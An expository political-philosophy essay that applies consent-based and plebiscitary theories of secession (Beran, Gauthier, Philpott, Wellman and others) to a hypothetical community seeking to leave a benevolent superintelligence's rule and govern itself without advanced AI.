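# Choice Theories of Secession and Whether Human Communities Could Govern Themselves Without Advanced AI

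## What secession is, and the case of a community leaving rule by a superintelligence

Secession occurs when a group withdraws itself and its territory from a state's authority to form its own polity. Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, and Croatia left the Yugoslav federation in the early 1990s. Philosophers long wrote little about such events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, they took up the subject after secessions became more frequent and the case for self-government by minorities within states gained support. Meanwhile, freer trade and less fear of conquest had made small states seem more workable.

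Most of these philosophers accept that a group may leave a state that gravely and persistently abuses it, if nothing else will end the abuse. They disagree about whether a group may leave a just state. Under a choice theory of secession, it may, provided that a majority wants to go and that both the new polity and the one left behind can still protect people's rights. A hard case for such theories is rule by an artificial intelligence that governs better than any human officials could. Some of its subjects might still prefer to rule themselves, even though they might do it less well.

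A territory can change its ruler in other ways. In irredentist secession, a group takes its land out of one state to join a neighbouring one. The leaders of Czechoslovakia agreed to split the whole country into two new states. Outside powers partitioned Poland, and Malaysia expelled Singapore, which became sovereign without seeking to.

Emigration differs from all of these because emigrants leave the land behind. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* quotes the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who observes that people who claim a right to emigrate challenge the state's control over exit but not its authority over those who remain. Secessionists stay where they are and deny that the state still has authority over them and their territory. A government could therefore let anyone move away at any time without settling whether a town or province may stay put and govern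 itself.

It also matters whether the state agrees to the secession. Norway and Sweden negotiated their separation. The Supreme Court of Canada has said that if a substantial majority in Quebec voted yes to a clear question on secession, the Canadian government would have to negotiate in good faith. Secession is unilateral when the group leaves without the state's consent or constitutional authorization. Philosophers have concentrated on unilateral secession, which is more common than negotiated secession, more contentious and much more likely to lead to violence.

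### Permission, claim-right and defeat

A group's "right to secede" can be either a permission or a claim-right. A permission means only that the group does nothing wrong by leaving. A claim-right means that other people, including the state, also have a duty not to obstruct it. Two passengers who spot the same empty seat each have a permission to take it, and neither has a duty to hold back for the other. Likewise, if a group has only a permission to secede, it may try to leave and the state may perhaps try to stop it, without either acting wrongly.

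According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers seldom distinguish a permission to secede from a claim-right to secede, and this weakens their imagined cases. Someone can think it would be fine for a group to leave without thinking that the state must let it. A government run by a superintelligence could presumably find many ways to frustrate a departure without using force. A permission would give little protection against this, so the community in the example below needs a claim-right.

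Writers on secession usually treat the claim-right as *pro tanto*, meaning that it binds others unless a weightier consideration defeats it. An absolute right would oblige others not to interfere even with a secession that was about to start a war, and hardly anyone believes that. With a *pro tanto* right, a group cannot tell whether its claim will prevail until the theorist specifies what can defeat it. But the right does shift the burden of argument to whoever wants to stop the group, since they must name the consideration that outweighs its claim. Theorists who disagree about what gives a group its claim will often reach the same verdict if they agree about what defeats it.

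A choice theorist can hold that when secession threatens mass violence, the group keeps its right to secede but the danger overrides it. The encyclopedia's entry argues instead that the danger removes the right. A claim-right exists only where others have a duty not to interfere, and nobody has a duty to stand by while a secession starts a massacre. For this reason, the entry argues that choice theories are plausible for low-risk separations such as Norway's, but that requiring prior injustice is more plausible for high-risk ones such as Croatia's.

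The two accounts have much the same implications for outsiders deciding whether to intervene. They differ more in what the group is entitled to afterwards. If danger merely overrode the group's right to secede, the group arguably has a claim to the nearest substitute, such as wide autonomy inside the state, and a claim to leave once the danger has passed. A group that never had the right would need a separate argument for autonomy.

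### The theories and their two conditions

Moore (2000), in *The Ethics of Secession and a Normative Theory of Nationalism*, sorts theories of secession into just-cause, national and choice theories. Just-cause theories, now more often called remedial theories, hold that a group may secede unilaterally only as a remedy for serious injustice. Buchanan is their best-known defender. National theories hold that a nation may have its own state because it is a nation, whether or not anyone has wronged it. Choice theories also don't require injustice. Speetzen and Wellman (2016), in *Choice Theories of Secession*, define them as holding that some groups may secede at their own discretion, and that these groups need not share a culture, a language or a history.

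The labels overlap, which can mislead. Some writers call both nationalist and choice theories "primary-right" theories, because both allow a group to secede even if it has suffered no injustice, and some use "choice theory" just as broadly. Choice theories that require no shared identity are usually called "plebiscitary", because they base the right to secede on a vote of the people living in an area, as nationalists base it on nationhood.

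A group that agrees only about how it wants to be governed fits badly into either of the other families, because it may have suffered no injustice and need not be a nation. Some philosophers have thought that a permanent political minority, a group whose basic idea of what the state is for will never prevail in it, has a special claim. Anna Stilz, who works on territorial rights, argues that the state's institutions should respond to such a group's lasting alienation, so long as the group's aims are compatible with basic justice. She expects that response usually to be autonomy within the state, because without injustice the group's claim will seldom outweigh stability and the risk of violence. Nobody has yet worked out a full theory on which permanent minorities may secede, so the plebiscitary theories have the most to offer.

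The best-known choice theory of secession is Christopher Wellman's. He bases the right to secede on the value of self-determination and sets two kinds of condition on it. First, a majority of the people in the territory must vote to leave. Second, both sides must have competent government afterwards. The new polity must be able and willing to perform the functions that make a state legitimate, above all protecting its members' rights (the capacity condition). The polity left behind must still be able to perform them (the remainder condition).

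When a region secedes from an ordinary state, the remainder condition can be the harder one to meet. Critics of Wellman raise cases like Catalonia, a rich region whose independence might leave Spain unable to pay for its welfare state. Whether such a case fails the condition depends on which functions a state must be able to perform. Wellman appears to have in mind basic rights and justice, public order and essential infrastructure, which is much less than a modern welfare state provides.

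### The worked example

Suppose a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field, including governing, runs the government of a large territory. It keeps the peace and protects people's rights well. Call this government the superintelligent order. A community of 300,000 people in the territory, 200,000 of them voters, wants to form its own polity and run it without advanced AI. The new polity would have human officials and ordinary software, but no AI system that could govern in the officials' place. The superintelligent order has not treated the community unjustly, and the community has a good claim to the place where it lives.

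No superintelligence governs a human community. But when Rost surveyed the question in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (April 2026), leaders of the major AI laboratories were projecting that superintelligence would arrive within years.

The example assumes that the superintelligence governs well and respects people's rights. If it violated those rights, remedial theorists would already allow the community to leave, and a choice theory would add nothing. Good government also makes the capacity condition harder to meet. Human officials have a fair chance of governing better than a bad state but, by hypothesis, no chance of governing better than a superintelligence. Whether the community meets the condition therefore depends largely on whether its officials must match the superintelligence. The remainder condition hardly matters, because the superintelligence would lose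 little of its ability to govern if 300,000 people left.

The ban on advanced AI has a similar effect. A community that could take along or hire a copy of the superintelligence would easily meet the capacity condition, but it would have escaped very little. The community's population of 300,000 lies between those of Barbados and Iceland, both sovereign states, so its small size alone is not a reason to dismiss its prospects.

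The most contestable assumption is that the community has suffered no injustice. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled are roughly comparable in cognitive ability, and that core requirements of legitimate rule fail when they are not. To show this, Rost sets out six tests for any proposal to give an AI a governing role, concerning legitimacy, accountability, the possibility of correction or shutdown, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience. A superintelligence with a bounded mandate fails four of them. Better institutional design might repair the failures on scope and resilience, but Rost sees no such repair for the other two.

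One concern is justification. On a view that goes back to John Rawls, political power is legitimate only if citizens can understand and accept the reasons for it, and they may be unable to understand a superintelligence's reasons. The other is domination. In Philip Pettit's republican theory, people are unfree whenever someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if they are kind and never use it. People would struggle to control a government that understands them far better than they understand it. So even a benevolent superintelligence would dominate the people it rules, unless they could effectively contest its decisions.

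Rost's standard is demanding, because a proposal must pass all six tests, and Rost concedes that existing bodies of unelected experts, such as central banks, do not pass them all perfectly. Still, the argument from domination does not depend on the tests, and it has some force against the example. The assumption should therefore be read narrowly, to mean only that the superintelligent order has committed none of the wrongs that remedial theorists usually list, such as mass violations of human rights, unjust annexation or the breaking of an agreement on autonomy. If uncontrolled rule is itself a serious injustice, the community has a remedial ground for leaving in addition to any that a choice theory gives it. Otherwise, its case for leaving depends entirely on the choice theory.

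This report assumes for convenience that the community has a claim to its land, which favours the community. Lea Brilmayer, a legal scholar, has stressed that secessionists take part of a state's territory as well as founding a new association. Opponents of secession can argue that citizens who are free to settle anywhere in a state have a stake in all of it, including the part that wants to leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the leading theories of secession is complete on this point. Granting the land sets aside one of the stronger objections to plebiscitary theories, and leaves the community's ability to govern and the vote to be settled.

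The example does not specify whether the superintelligence would agree to the departure. If it did, the community would be leaving by agreement, as Norway did, and nobody would need to invoke a unilateral right. The theory would still be useful, because a government that wants to treat people justly has to know whether it must agree to their departure or may refuse.

No published work appears to apply theories of secession to rule by a superintelligence. Wellman, Buchanan and their critics wrote about ordinary states, so applying their conditions for secession here extends their arguments to a case they did not consider. Rost uses theories of government to examine whether such rule could be legitimate, but not who might leave it.

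The nearest proposal is a post on the internet forum LessWrong by the user kh, *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*. ("Fooming" is slang for an AI's rapid improvement of itself, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) kh argues that anyone who sets off such a process should try to ensure that each person now alive can choose to live in a galaxy where AGI is banned for good. People who chose this would wake on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible, with institutions as close as possible to today's. Nobody should manipulate people before they choose, and ideally each person would be asked as they were before AGI existed. kh does not expect the option to survive a real foom, and offers it largely as a way to think harder about what a good outcome would require.

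This is closer to emigration than to secession. Each person chooses individually, so a majority can't take a minority with it, and those who leave give up their homes. kh also attaches no capacity condition. If the people in the galaxy were about to kill themselves with engineered pathogens, or if they turned to fascism, the rest of the universe would not intervene. One AI system would still stay with them, only to enforce the ban, and kh thinks it would plausibly have to remain more capable than the humans there forever.

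## Consent and democratic choice as grounds for leaving

kh's proposal avoids a difficulty that every theory of secession has to face, because people would leave one by one. People who want to govern themselves on the land where they already live have to decide together, because one house can't easily have a different government from the next. Several choice theorists start from the freedom of the individual and try to get from there to a vote that binds everybody in a territory.

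### Beran's argument from consent

In a 1984 article, which he defended in 1988 and restated in 1998, the philosopher Harry Beran made the most direct attempt to base a right to secede on consent. He holds that adults have a right to run their own lives, including the right to choose whom they associate with. Liberals already accept this about marriage and work, and Beran extends it to the state. As Webb (2006) reconstructs the argument in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, people have moral authority over themselves, so only their own consent can make them members of an association, and a state has no enforceable claim on them beyond what they have freely accepted.

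Most people become citizens at birth, so their later silence is evidence of consent only if they had some way to refuse. In *Plebiscitary Theory of Secession*, Pavlović explains that, on Beran's view, a state is legitimate as long as no citizen contests its make-up. Once some do, they have the same right to change the arrangement as the people who founded the state, and a referendum on secession is one way to exercise that right.

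People can also refuse consent by emigrating, but they have to give up their homes to escape an authority they may never have accepted. Beran holds that people who have a right to the land they occupy may also change who is sovereign over it. Individuals can't do this separately, because a state could hardly function if each dissenter could remove their own land from it. He therefore gives the right to groups that live together in one area, and a majority of the area's inhabitants can exercise it.

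He also argued that legitimate majority rule presupposes a right of this kind. On his view, a minority has reason to accept defeat in a vote because it forms one people with the majority, so the majority cannot settle whether they are one people by outvoting the minority.

The step from persons to land is the weakest of these. Beran gives several grounds on which people may claim a territory: it is their traditional homeland, their community needs it to survive, they acquired it justly, or everyone is due a fair share of the earth. Freeman (1999), in *The right to self-determination in international politics*, finds that Beran never connects these grounds coherently with each other or with his liberal premises. This gap is serious because the claim to land turns an individual's freedom to leave into a group's right to take a region along. It matters less for the community in the worked example,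 which is assumed to have a good claim to its land.

On this theory, the right to secede does not depend on how well the existing government rules. Freeman notes that for Beran, violations of human rights are neither necessary nor sufficient for that right. A government that nobody can leave fails Beran's test however well it rules. The community would have to show that most of its members no longer wanted to belong, but not that the superintelligent order had wronged it or that human officials would do better.

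Webb objects that many duties don't rest on consent. Parents can't end their obligations to a child by withdrawing their agreement to be parents, and a doctor must consider a patient's interests whether or not the doctor ever consented to do so. These cases show that consent isn't the only source of duty, but they count less against the community than they seem to, because in both cases the stronger party is the one who may not leave. A grown child may leave home and a patient may refuse treatment. Applied to the superintelligent order, the cases suggest that a superintelligence in charge of human beings should not abandon them. They would suggest that the human beings must stay only if competent adults stood to a superintelligence as small children stand to their parents, and few liberals would accept that.

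Beran doesn't think that every group must get its way. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn, in *Democracy, Free Association and Boundary Delimitation*, quote his formula: a territorially concentrated group may secede "if it wants to and if it is morally and practically possible". His 1984 article lists circumstances that may justify a refusal. In paraphrase, a state may have grounds to refuse when:

- the group is too small to take on the basic responsibilities of an independent state;
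- it won't let sub-groups within it secede, although they morally and practically could;
- it wants to exploit or oppress a sub-group that can't secede in turn, for instance because its members live scattered;
- it occupies land away from the state's borders, so that its departure would create an enclave;
- it occupies land that is essential to the existing state culturally, economically or militarily;
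- it occupies land with a disproportionately high share of the existing state's economic resources.

Only the clause on size concerns the ability to govern. Read literally, it requires only enough people, which the community has, though it could still lack judges or engineers. The clauses on essential land and on resources protect the state left behind. *Secession and Political Capacity* notes that Beran and Gauthier both add requirements of fairness that go beyond having enough ability to govern. A superintelligent order could rarely invoke these clauses against 300,000 people, though it might if they lived above its main water supply.

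### Secession from the seceders

Beran makes the right to secede recursive by requiring a seceding group to let its own sub-groups leave. A district can leave a community under the same rule the community used to secede, and a neighbourhood can leave the district in the same way. In his 1998 restatement, the smaller community's right always overrides the larger one's if they disagree about borders. Beran's reason is that each further vote moves a boundary only where a local majority disagrees with the majority around it, so it increases the number of people who live in a political association they want.

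Suppose 120,000 of the community's 200,000 voters choose to leave the superintelligent order and the rest choose to stay. One district, a port, has 50,000 of these voters, 35,000 of whom want to stay, so the port votes to return to the superintelligent order. A neighborhood inside the port has 10,000 voters, 8,000 of whom prefer human government, so it votes to rejoin the community.

| Stage | Voters under the government they prefer | Voters under the other one |
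|---|---|---|
| Everyone remains under the superintelligent order | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| The community leaves as a whole | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| The port returns to the superintelligent order | 140,000 | 60,000 |
| The quarter rejoins the community | 146,000 | 54,000 |

The gains shrink quickly. Of the 54,000 voters still dissatisfied with the final borders, 45,000 live among the majority in the rest of the community, and no reasonable border could separate them. The last step also creates an enclave, which Beran listed in 1984 as a possible ground for refusing secession. By 1998 he accepted that some states might contain independent microstates or pockets of another state's territory. He thought that if Yugoslavia's republics had broken up by this method, many Serbian communities in Bosnia and Croatia would have joined Serbia, and some Croatian communities would probably have joined Croatia.

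Critics fear "indefinite divisibility", a world of ever smaller and more quarrelsome states. Freeman reports four answers from Beran. First, secession is almost never justified if it leads to war, although the blame for a war falls on whoever starts it. Second, war aside, the liberal case for secession outweighs the worry about fragmentation. Third, groups will limit themselves out of self-interest, since very small states are costly to run. Fourth, existing states can make concessions that take away the wish to leave. Freeman adds the historian Alfred Cobban's observation that small states have not been more likely than great powers to fight each other, and concludes that neither Beran nor his critics can rely on simple generalisations.

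Self-interest would not restrain secession from the community as it does in an ordinary state. There, a district that breaks away has to set up and run its own government. The port would avoid that burden by joining a superintelligent order that already governs well instead of creating a new, untried administration. The requirement to be large enough would not hold it back either, since the superintelligent order could absorb a port, a street or a single house with equal ease. Both limits on fragmentation apply only to people who want to rule themselves. Recursive secession would therefore tend to move districts from the community to the superintelligent order, and the first to leave might be those that the community's hospitals or food supply depended on.

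The new polity could refuse to release the port because it is economically essential, which Beran's list may allow. But if it did this too readily, it would become a group that refuses to let its own sub-groups secede, which is a ground for denying the community's own claim. The community would therefore need to know before its vote which districts it could do without.

Recursion also exposes movements that don't accept the implications of their own argument. After the Catalan government tried to hold an independence referendum in October 2017, opponents promoted Tabarnia, an imaginary region around Barcelona and Tarragona that would use the separatists' "right to decide" to leave Catalonia and stay in Spain. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn use the case to argue that separatists who speak the language of free association appeal to the nation instead once a part of Catalonia claims the same freedom.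 A community that wants to live without advanced AI has no nation to appeal to, so it could avoid this charge, but only if it would let a district leave.

The legal philosopher Lister argues that certain leading theories of secession would make population transfers almost inevitable in practice, even though the theorists don't support such transfers. A recursive rule creates an incentive for them, because each side does better in the next local vote if its opponents have left the district.

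### Gauthier's freedom to associate

David Gauthier reached a similar conclusion in 1994 without making consent the source of all political obligation. He argues that each person has a right to associate with whomever she wishes, but that it can only be a "weak" right. If Anna wants to share a state with Ben but he doesn't want to share one with her, they can't both have their way. People must therefore coordinate their use of the right so that as many as possible are in associations that both sides want.

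He compares secession to divorce. A marriage needs two willing partners, so either can end it without first proving cruelty. By the same reasoning, nobody has a right to keep an unwilling region in a political union, however well the union treats it. The rest of the state can't simply outvote the region either, because the union they want requires the region's willingness too.

The comparison with divorce fails in a few places. A spouse decides for one person, but a region decides by majority, so 120,000 people could take another 80,000 out of a state without their consent. Divorce law also settles who gets the house and who pays whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing Wellman's use of the same analogy, points out that courts can order a former spouse to keep paying and can enforce the order, whereas no comparable body has authority over a state and the region that left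 it. Gauthier requires that secession be on fair terms, but his theory provides no equivalent court to enforce them.

In cases like Catalonia, the worry is for the state left behind. But a state run by a superintelligence would be overwhelmingly stronger than the community leaving it, and could make the community keep any promise. The community couldn't do the same in return. It would keep whatever it received in the settlement, such as water rights or access to medicines, only as long as the superintelligence continued to act justly.

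### Autonomy, equality and the vote

Daniel Philpott (1995) defends self-determination on democratic grounds. Autonomous people direct their own lives, and because politics shapes much of a life, they must also take part in politics. Philpott describes democracy as the exercise of autonomy in that realm. A group that governs itself more independently gives its members more participation and better representation, so in his view any group in a defined territory that wants this has a prima facie (or *pro tanto*) right to self-determination. Luque (2020), in *The "Who"*, stresses that the members need only share the wish to govern themselves together, and may differ in religion, race or party.

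Philpott denies that the rest of the state should vote on a group's secession. He argues that autonomy is a right to govern oneself, which doesn't include a right to restrict other people's autonomy in order to keep governing them. He requires that the new unit not threaten the old state's security and that it protect the minorities inside its borders. Grievances strengthen a group's claim to secede but aren't required.

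Freeman thinks that Philpott's theory is not very different from Beran's, because both rest on the self-governing individual, but their difference in emphasis matters a good deal for a community under a superintelligence. Webb asks choice theorists what liberal reason anyone could have for leaving a liberal state, which he defines as a functioning democracy that gives its citizens equal political, civil and cultural rights. Those citizens seem to gain no new freedom by leaving. But the superintelligent order in the example need not be a democracy. It may protect every private liberty and still give people no real part in governing. Philpott's argument would then give them a reason to leave that a Quebecker doesn't have.

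The strength of that reason depends on how the order makes decisions. If people vote on its aims and the superintelligence only carries them out, they already have some of what Philpott values. He also counts greater autonomy within a federal state as a form of self-determination, so the order could meet the community's claim by making it a self-governing province. But it is doubtful that a province governs itself in any serious sense if a superintelligence can overrule it. Philpott's argument alone doesn't establish that the community may have full independence.

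David Copp grounds self-determination in equality. If the people of an existing state may decide their own political status, then denying that choice to a comparable society inside the state treats its members unequally. In his 1998 proposal, the right belongs to what he calls territorial and political societies, which are, roughly, populations that share a social life in a territory and either have a state or are able and willing to form one. A vote shows that such a society wants independence, but voters who merely live within the same boundary don't become such a society by voting. Copp also proposed including the right in international law, with a procedure that groups and states could follow to resolve a dispute.

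Copp's restriction would matter to the community. If its members are the long-settled inhabitants of an island who share schools, towns and businesses, they already look like a society. If they moved to one valley from all over the territory to vote, they may still be becoming one. Beran would let both groups leave, provided they had a right to the land, but on Copp's view the second group might have to live together for some time first.

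In 2021, Moisés Vaca and Marc Artiga combined several of these ideas in what they call a plebiscitary theory. They argue that respect for individuals requires respect for the self-determination of the groups they form, and that secession is a justified exercise of self-determination if six conditions are met. The group must be eligible, which requires at least that it can form a viable state. The terms must be fair to the state it leaves, and the new state must not threaten that state's security. The new state must not violate basic rights or further standards of justice within its borders, and it must give its minority groups equal institutional standing. The decision must follow democratic procedures, either jointly with the existing state or, if there is no agreement, at least within the seceding territory. A group that has suffered one of the injustices on the remedial theorists' lists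 has a right to secede even if it does not meet all six conditions.

Anna Stilz's example of benevolent colonialism is meant to show why self-determination matters even where government is good. Most people think it would be wrong for a foreign power to take over a country without its consent, even if it gave the country perfectly just institutions. Stilz explains the wrong by the country's loss of control over its own institutions. This is the closest case to the superintelligent order in the literature on secession. The likeness is only partial, because a colonial power takes control from outside, while how the superintelligence came to govern is left unspecified. Its subjects, or their parents, may have voted for it.

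### Is a majority's consent anyone else's?

Each of these accounts starts from individuals but lets a majority decide. If consent is what makes rule rightful, it seems that everyone ought to consent. No territorial state could meet that standard, because one refusal would block a law and any household could remove its land from the courts' jurisdiction. Some libertarians accept this result and hold that anyone who has never agreed to a government's authority may secede alone. Beran, Philpott and Gauthier allow only territorial groups to secede, and let a majority decide for everyone. The 80,000 who voted to stay under the superintelligence then have the same complaint the community had, that they live under a government they rejected.

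Graíño Ferrer and Kühn see a leap in this argument, because Beran finds the right in the individual but lets a group exercise it. They consider the leap to a district shorter than the leap to a nation, but still a leap. They add that people rarely choose their neighbours for political reasons, so living near one another is poor evidence of a wish to associate. Luque reports a related objection to Philpott from the philosopher Alan Patten, who argues that when supporters and opponents of secession live side by side, either allowing or forbidding it disrespects the autonomy of one side.

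Philpott concedes that a state can't guarantee everyone the government of their choice, and calls majority rule the next-best alternative. Wellman, who doesn't rest his own theory on consent, defends majority rule by comparing worst cases. A vote to secede could disappoint up to 49 per cent, while a ban on unilateral secession could let 1 per cent keep the other 99 in a state they want to leave. Vaca and Artiga say that every democratic decision has losers, which doesn't normally mean that it violates anyone's autonomy.

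The comparison with ordinary votes is the weakest of these replies. Someone who loses a vote on taxes still belongs to the same people and may win next time, while someone who loses a vote on secession may lose the country in which he hoped to win. Philpott and Wellman's reply is stronger, because the 80,000 will live under a government they reject if the community leaves, and the 120,000 will if it stays. So the objection that majority rule isn't consent doesn't support the existing state, which doesn't have everyone's consent either. But it does mean that choice theorists can no longer argue that nobody may rule people without their agreement, only that, other things being equal, more people should live under governments they accept.

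Applying that weaker principle requires deciding whose votes count. Luque imagines that 51 per cent of Catalans want independence while 90 per cent of all Spaniards, including some Catalans, oppose it. The two counts give opposite answers. Philpott's rule that nobody may restrict another group's autonomy helps only if Catalans already count as a separate group, which is what the two sides dispute. Vaca and Artiga reply that letting the whole state decide also has strange results, since a region would have to stay even if everyone in it, and 49 per cent of the whole state's population, voted for it to leave. Gauthier's point about willing partners is a better reason for counting locally, because the Spaniards who vote no are asking for an association that its other members may not want. But his point doesn't settle which local population to count, since it applies to Barcelona as much as to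 Catalonia.

Patten has proposed a different way of adding up preferences. In a typical disputed region, some people identify only with the region, some only with the whole state, and others with both. Secession fully satisfies the first group but gives the rest very little. A state that recognises both identities gives everyone something, and Patten thinks this is usually better. In reply, Vaca and Artiga ask why the existing state would still be the fairest result in a region where 90 per cent want to leave, 5 per cent want to stay and 5 per cent feel they belong to both. They also think Patten confuses a reason against seceding with a reason against having the right to secede, since a group may have a right to make a choice that it would do better not to make.

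Patten's compromise would make the community a province with its own elected officials under the superintelligent order. Whether that gives everyone something depends on what the 120,000 object to. If they want local control over schools and planning, a province gives them most of what they want. If they object to a superintelligence having final authority over human beings, it gives them almost nothing, while the 80,000 keep nearly all they wanted.

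Mavrič (2012), in *Rethinking the Right to Secession*, concludes from the failure of unanimous consent that people can't have a right to secede simply because they want to leave, since a state is not a voluntary association and can't become one. She argues that a state keeps its borders as long as it has legitimate authority, and she thinks democratic authority is the best kind. Secession becomes justifiable when the state has lost that authority on both an intrinsic and an instrumental dimension. If the first concerns whether people rule as equals and the second what the government achieves for them, the superintelligent order may fail on the first, but by assumption it does very well on the second. Mavrič's theory allows more secessions than the usual remedial theories do, but it probably still wouldn't justify the community's secession.

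### How able each account requires the community to be

Of these theorists, Beran comes closest to a fixed standard. He requires a group to be big enough to take on the basic responsibilities of a state, regardless of how well the old state performed them, so the requirement is no stricter for a community leaving a superintelligence that governs very well. His other requirement may be harder for the community to meet, since it must still be able to carry out those responsibilities after any district that prefers the superintelligence has gone back.

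For Vaca and Artiga, being able to form a viable state is only the first condition. The new state must also meet standards of justice and treat its minorities as equals, which can only be predicted because its government doesn't exist yet. When Patten doubted that seceders could promise to recognise minorities, Vaca and Artiga agreed that good intentions might not be enough, and suggested legal commitments or supervision by an international body. The community would face the same doubt about its courts and police, but it wouldn't have to show that it could govern as well as a superintelligence. A ban on advanced AI would also apply to the 80,000 people who wanted to keep it. That probably doesn't violate the condition of equal standing, which concerns the status of minority groups more than the content of policy. But a permanent ban that no later majority could lift would be harder to defend.

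Philpott's limits concern how the new unit treats its neighbours and minorities, and they allow a government that is clumsy but fair. Copp restricts the right to secede to societies capable of statehood. Neither gives a measure of competence that the community could use to judge whether its officials were good enough.

Gauthier's argument leaves unclear why competence should matter. Spouses may divorce even if each will manage a household worse alone, and adults who vote for less capable government can accept that risk for themselves. But when a couple has children, a divorce court considers the parents' ability to care for them. The community also has children, as well as 80,000 people who voted against leaving, and none of them has accepted the risk. In a theory based on consent, the capacity condition protects these people. It need not protect the 120,000 who voted to leave from their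 own choice, but they may impose that choice on the others only if the new government is good enough for those who did not choose it.

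## Wellman's view that the right to leave depends on the ability to govern

Beran and Gauthier derive a right to secede from people's freedom to choose their associates, then add that the group must be able to govern. Christopher Wellman gives this ability a much larger role, because he thinks any government's right to rule comes from doing the work of a state. Wellman (1995), in *A Defense of Secession and Political Self‐Determination*, argued for a right to leave even a just state, and he developed the argument ten years later in a book, *A Theory of Secession*.

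Wellman defends the right to secede without recommending secession. He suspects that people would mostly be better off if states formed larger unions, and compares his position to supporting no-fault divorce while thinking that too many couples separate. On his view, the community could have a right to leave the superintelligent order even if leaving were a mistake.

### From rescue to the right to leave

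Wellman sees the appeal of Gauthier's comparison with divorce, but he thinks an unlimited freedom to choose political partners would destroy states. A state has to govern an unbroken territory to keep the peace there, and it couldn't do that if it had authority only over the residents who consented.

Wellman also denies that most citizens have consented to being governed, even by voting, because the ballot never includes the option of having no government. He compares the voter to an abductee who tells her captor to shoot her rather than stab her, but who has not agreed to die. The comparison would also apply to an elected superintelligence. If no government on the ballot would have let people leave, voting for the winner would not have committed anyone to staying.

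So something other than consent must justify a state's use of force. Wellman explains what it is with a story, which Christopher Morris retells in his review of *A Theory of Secession*. Antonio picks up a hitchhiker, Bathsheba, agreeing to take her to the next town, Pleasantville, and no further. When they arrive, gangs are destroying whatever they can find, and she begs him to drive her away. Wellman thinks that Antonio must do so, although he never agreed to it and has no special tie to her, because she is in grave danger and he can help without unreasonable sacrifice. This is a samaritan duty, a duty to rescue a stranger.

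Wellman thinks that life without a state would be as dangerous as Pleasantville, and that people can escape it only through a political society that binds everyone in the area. Each citizen is therefore in Antonio's position. The law makes him bear a cost he never agreed to, because other people would be in danger if he and others like him were exempt. The whole argument then runs as follows:

1. Without a state, people would live in great danger.
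2. Only a state can remove this danger, and it has to coerce everyone in a continuous territory to do so, including people who never consented.
3. Nobody has a claim to be free of this coercion if exempting them would put others back in danger.
4. A state may therefore rule people without their consent, but only as far as the rescue requires.
5. Other things being equal, people should be free to run their own affairs, in groups as well as individually, so a state needs a justification for stopping them.
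6. If a group can perform a state's functions for itself, and the state it leaves can still perform them for everyone else, the group's departure puts nobody back in danger.
7. The state then has no justification for keeping the group, so the group may leave, however well the state has treated it.

Wellman derives both of his conditions on secession from the justification of the state. A group that couldn't keep the peace would expose its own members to the danger that states exist to remove, and a group whose departure ruined the old state would expose the people left in it to the same danger. For the same reason, Wellman doesn't require a group to be a nation, since a shared culture matters mainly when it helps people govern. If the community had kept running its own councils and clinics under the superintelligent order, that would count in its favour whether or not its members shared a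 language.

Wellman acknowledges that he assumes people should be free to run their own lives, and that his argument has no force for anyone who doubts this. He still has to argue for extending the principle from individuals to groups.

### Why a better governor may still have no right to govern

The superintelligent order could object that the community would be better off under its rule. But Wellman holds that the duty to respect a group's self-determination is *deontological*, meaning it can bind people even when breaking it would produce better results. Other people owe this duty to the group as a whole, which exercises its autonomy collectively.

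He considers three explanations of the duty and rejects them all: that groups matter in themselves, that self-determination serves the autonomy of individual members, and that it serves their well-being. Well-being couldn't support his conclusion, because if self-determination mattered only for making people better off, a ruler who made them even better off would do nothing wrong. Individual autonomy is a weak explanation too, because one voter among 200,000 controls almost nothing. An outsider who overrules the whole group therefore takes very little control from any one member.

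Wellman therefore defends the duty by arguing that people who deny it could not explain why other countries must respect the sovereignty of a just state, or why it would be wrong to colonise a people even if colonial rule improved their lives. They would also lose the usual case for democracy, since most people think citizens have a right to govern themselves even if an undemocratic government would get better results.

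Webb finds this circular. He presumes that colonisation seems wrong because it violates self-determination, the principle Wellman set out to justify. If the intuition has no further basis, Webb adds, the principle will lose its importance whenever intuitions change. The charge of circularity seems too strong. People were confident that colonial rule was wrong before they had any theory of group autonomy, and it is reasonable to prefer a theory that explains a firm judgement to one that conflicts with it. But this support is only as strong as the judgement, and it holds only if no other theory explains the judgement equally well.

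Distrust could also explain the intuition against colonial rule. Colonial governments claimed to be improving their subjects' lives while they took their land and labour, so people have good reason to distrust any ruler who makes that claim. This reason doesn't apply to the example of the superintelligent order, which assumes that the superintelligence governs well. If distrust explains most of the intuition about colonies, the intuition applies only weakly to the superintelligent order. But most people still object in Stilz's case of a foreign power that brings perfectly just institutions, which suggests that distrust doesn't explain the whole intuition.

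A second gap concerns timing. The community needs the judgement that it is wrong to keep ruling people who want to stop being ruled, as well as the judgement that it is wrong to take over a self-governing people. Colonial history supports Wellman here, because few people think that a well-run colony had to remain a colony.

Morris doubts the evidence from democracy. He thinks democracy has some value apart from its results, but not always enough to outweigh a less democratic system that promised better ones. He mentions the Federal Reserve, the higher courts and the Cabinet in the United States as examples of undemocratic institutions within republics. These examples support rule by a superintelligence less than they seem to. American voters can elect a Congress that rewrites the Federal Reserve's mandate, so the country has delegated a task without giving up control over it. Morris's point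 would directly support the superintelligent order only if its subjects could similarly change its mandate or dismiss it, and in that case the community would have much less reason to leave.

### What the superintelligent order could claim

An ordinary state can often claim that it needs a region. Morris observes that Canada would have very little oil without Alberta, and that France would feel more vulnerable to attack without Alsace-Lorraine. The superintelligent order could hardly claim to need a community of 300,000 people, and it could probably protect everyone who remained even if many other communities followed. A dangerous virus might escape from a laboratory in the new polity and spread across the border, but a superintelligence would be better placed than any existing state to protect its own people from it.

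The remainder condition is therefore easy to meet, so on Wellman's theory the superintelligent order can justify refusing secession only by showing that the community cannot govern itself.

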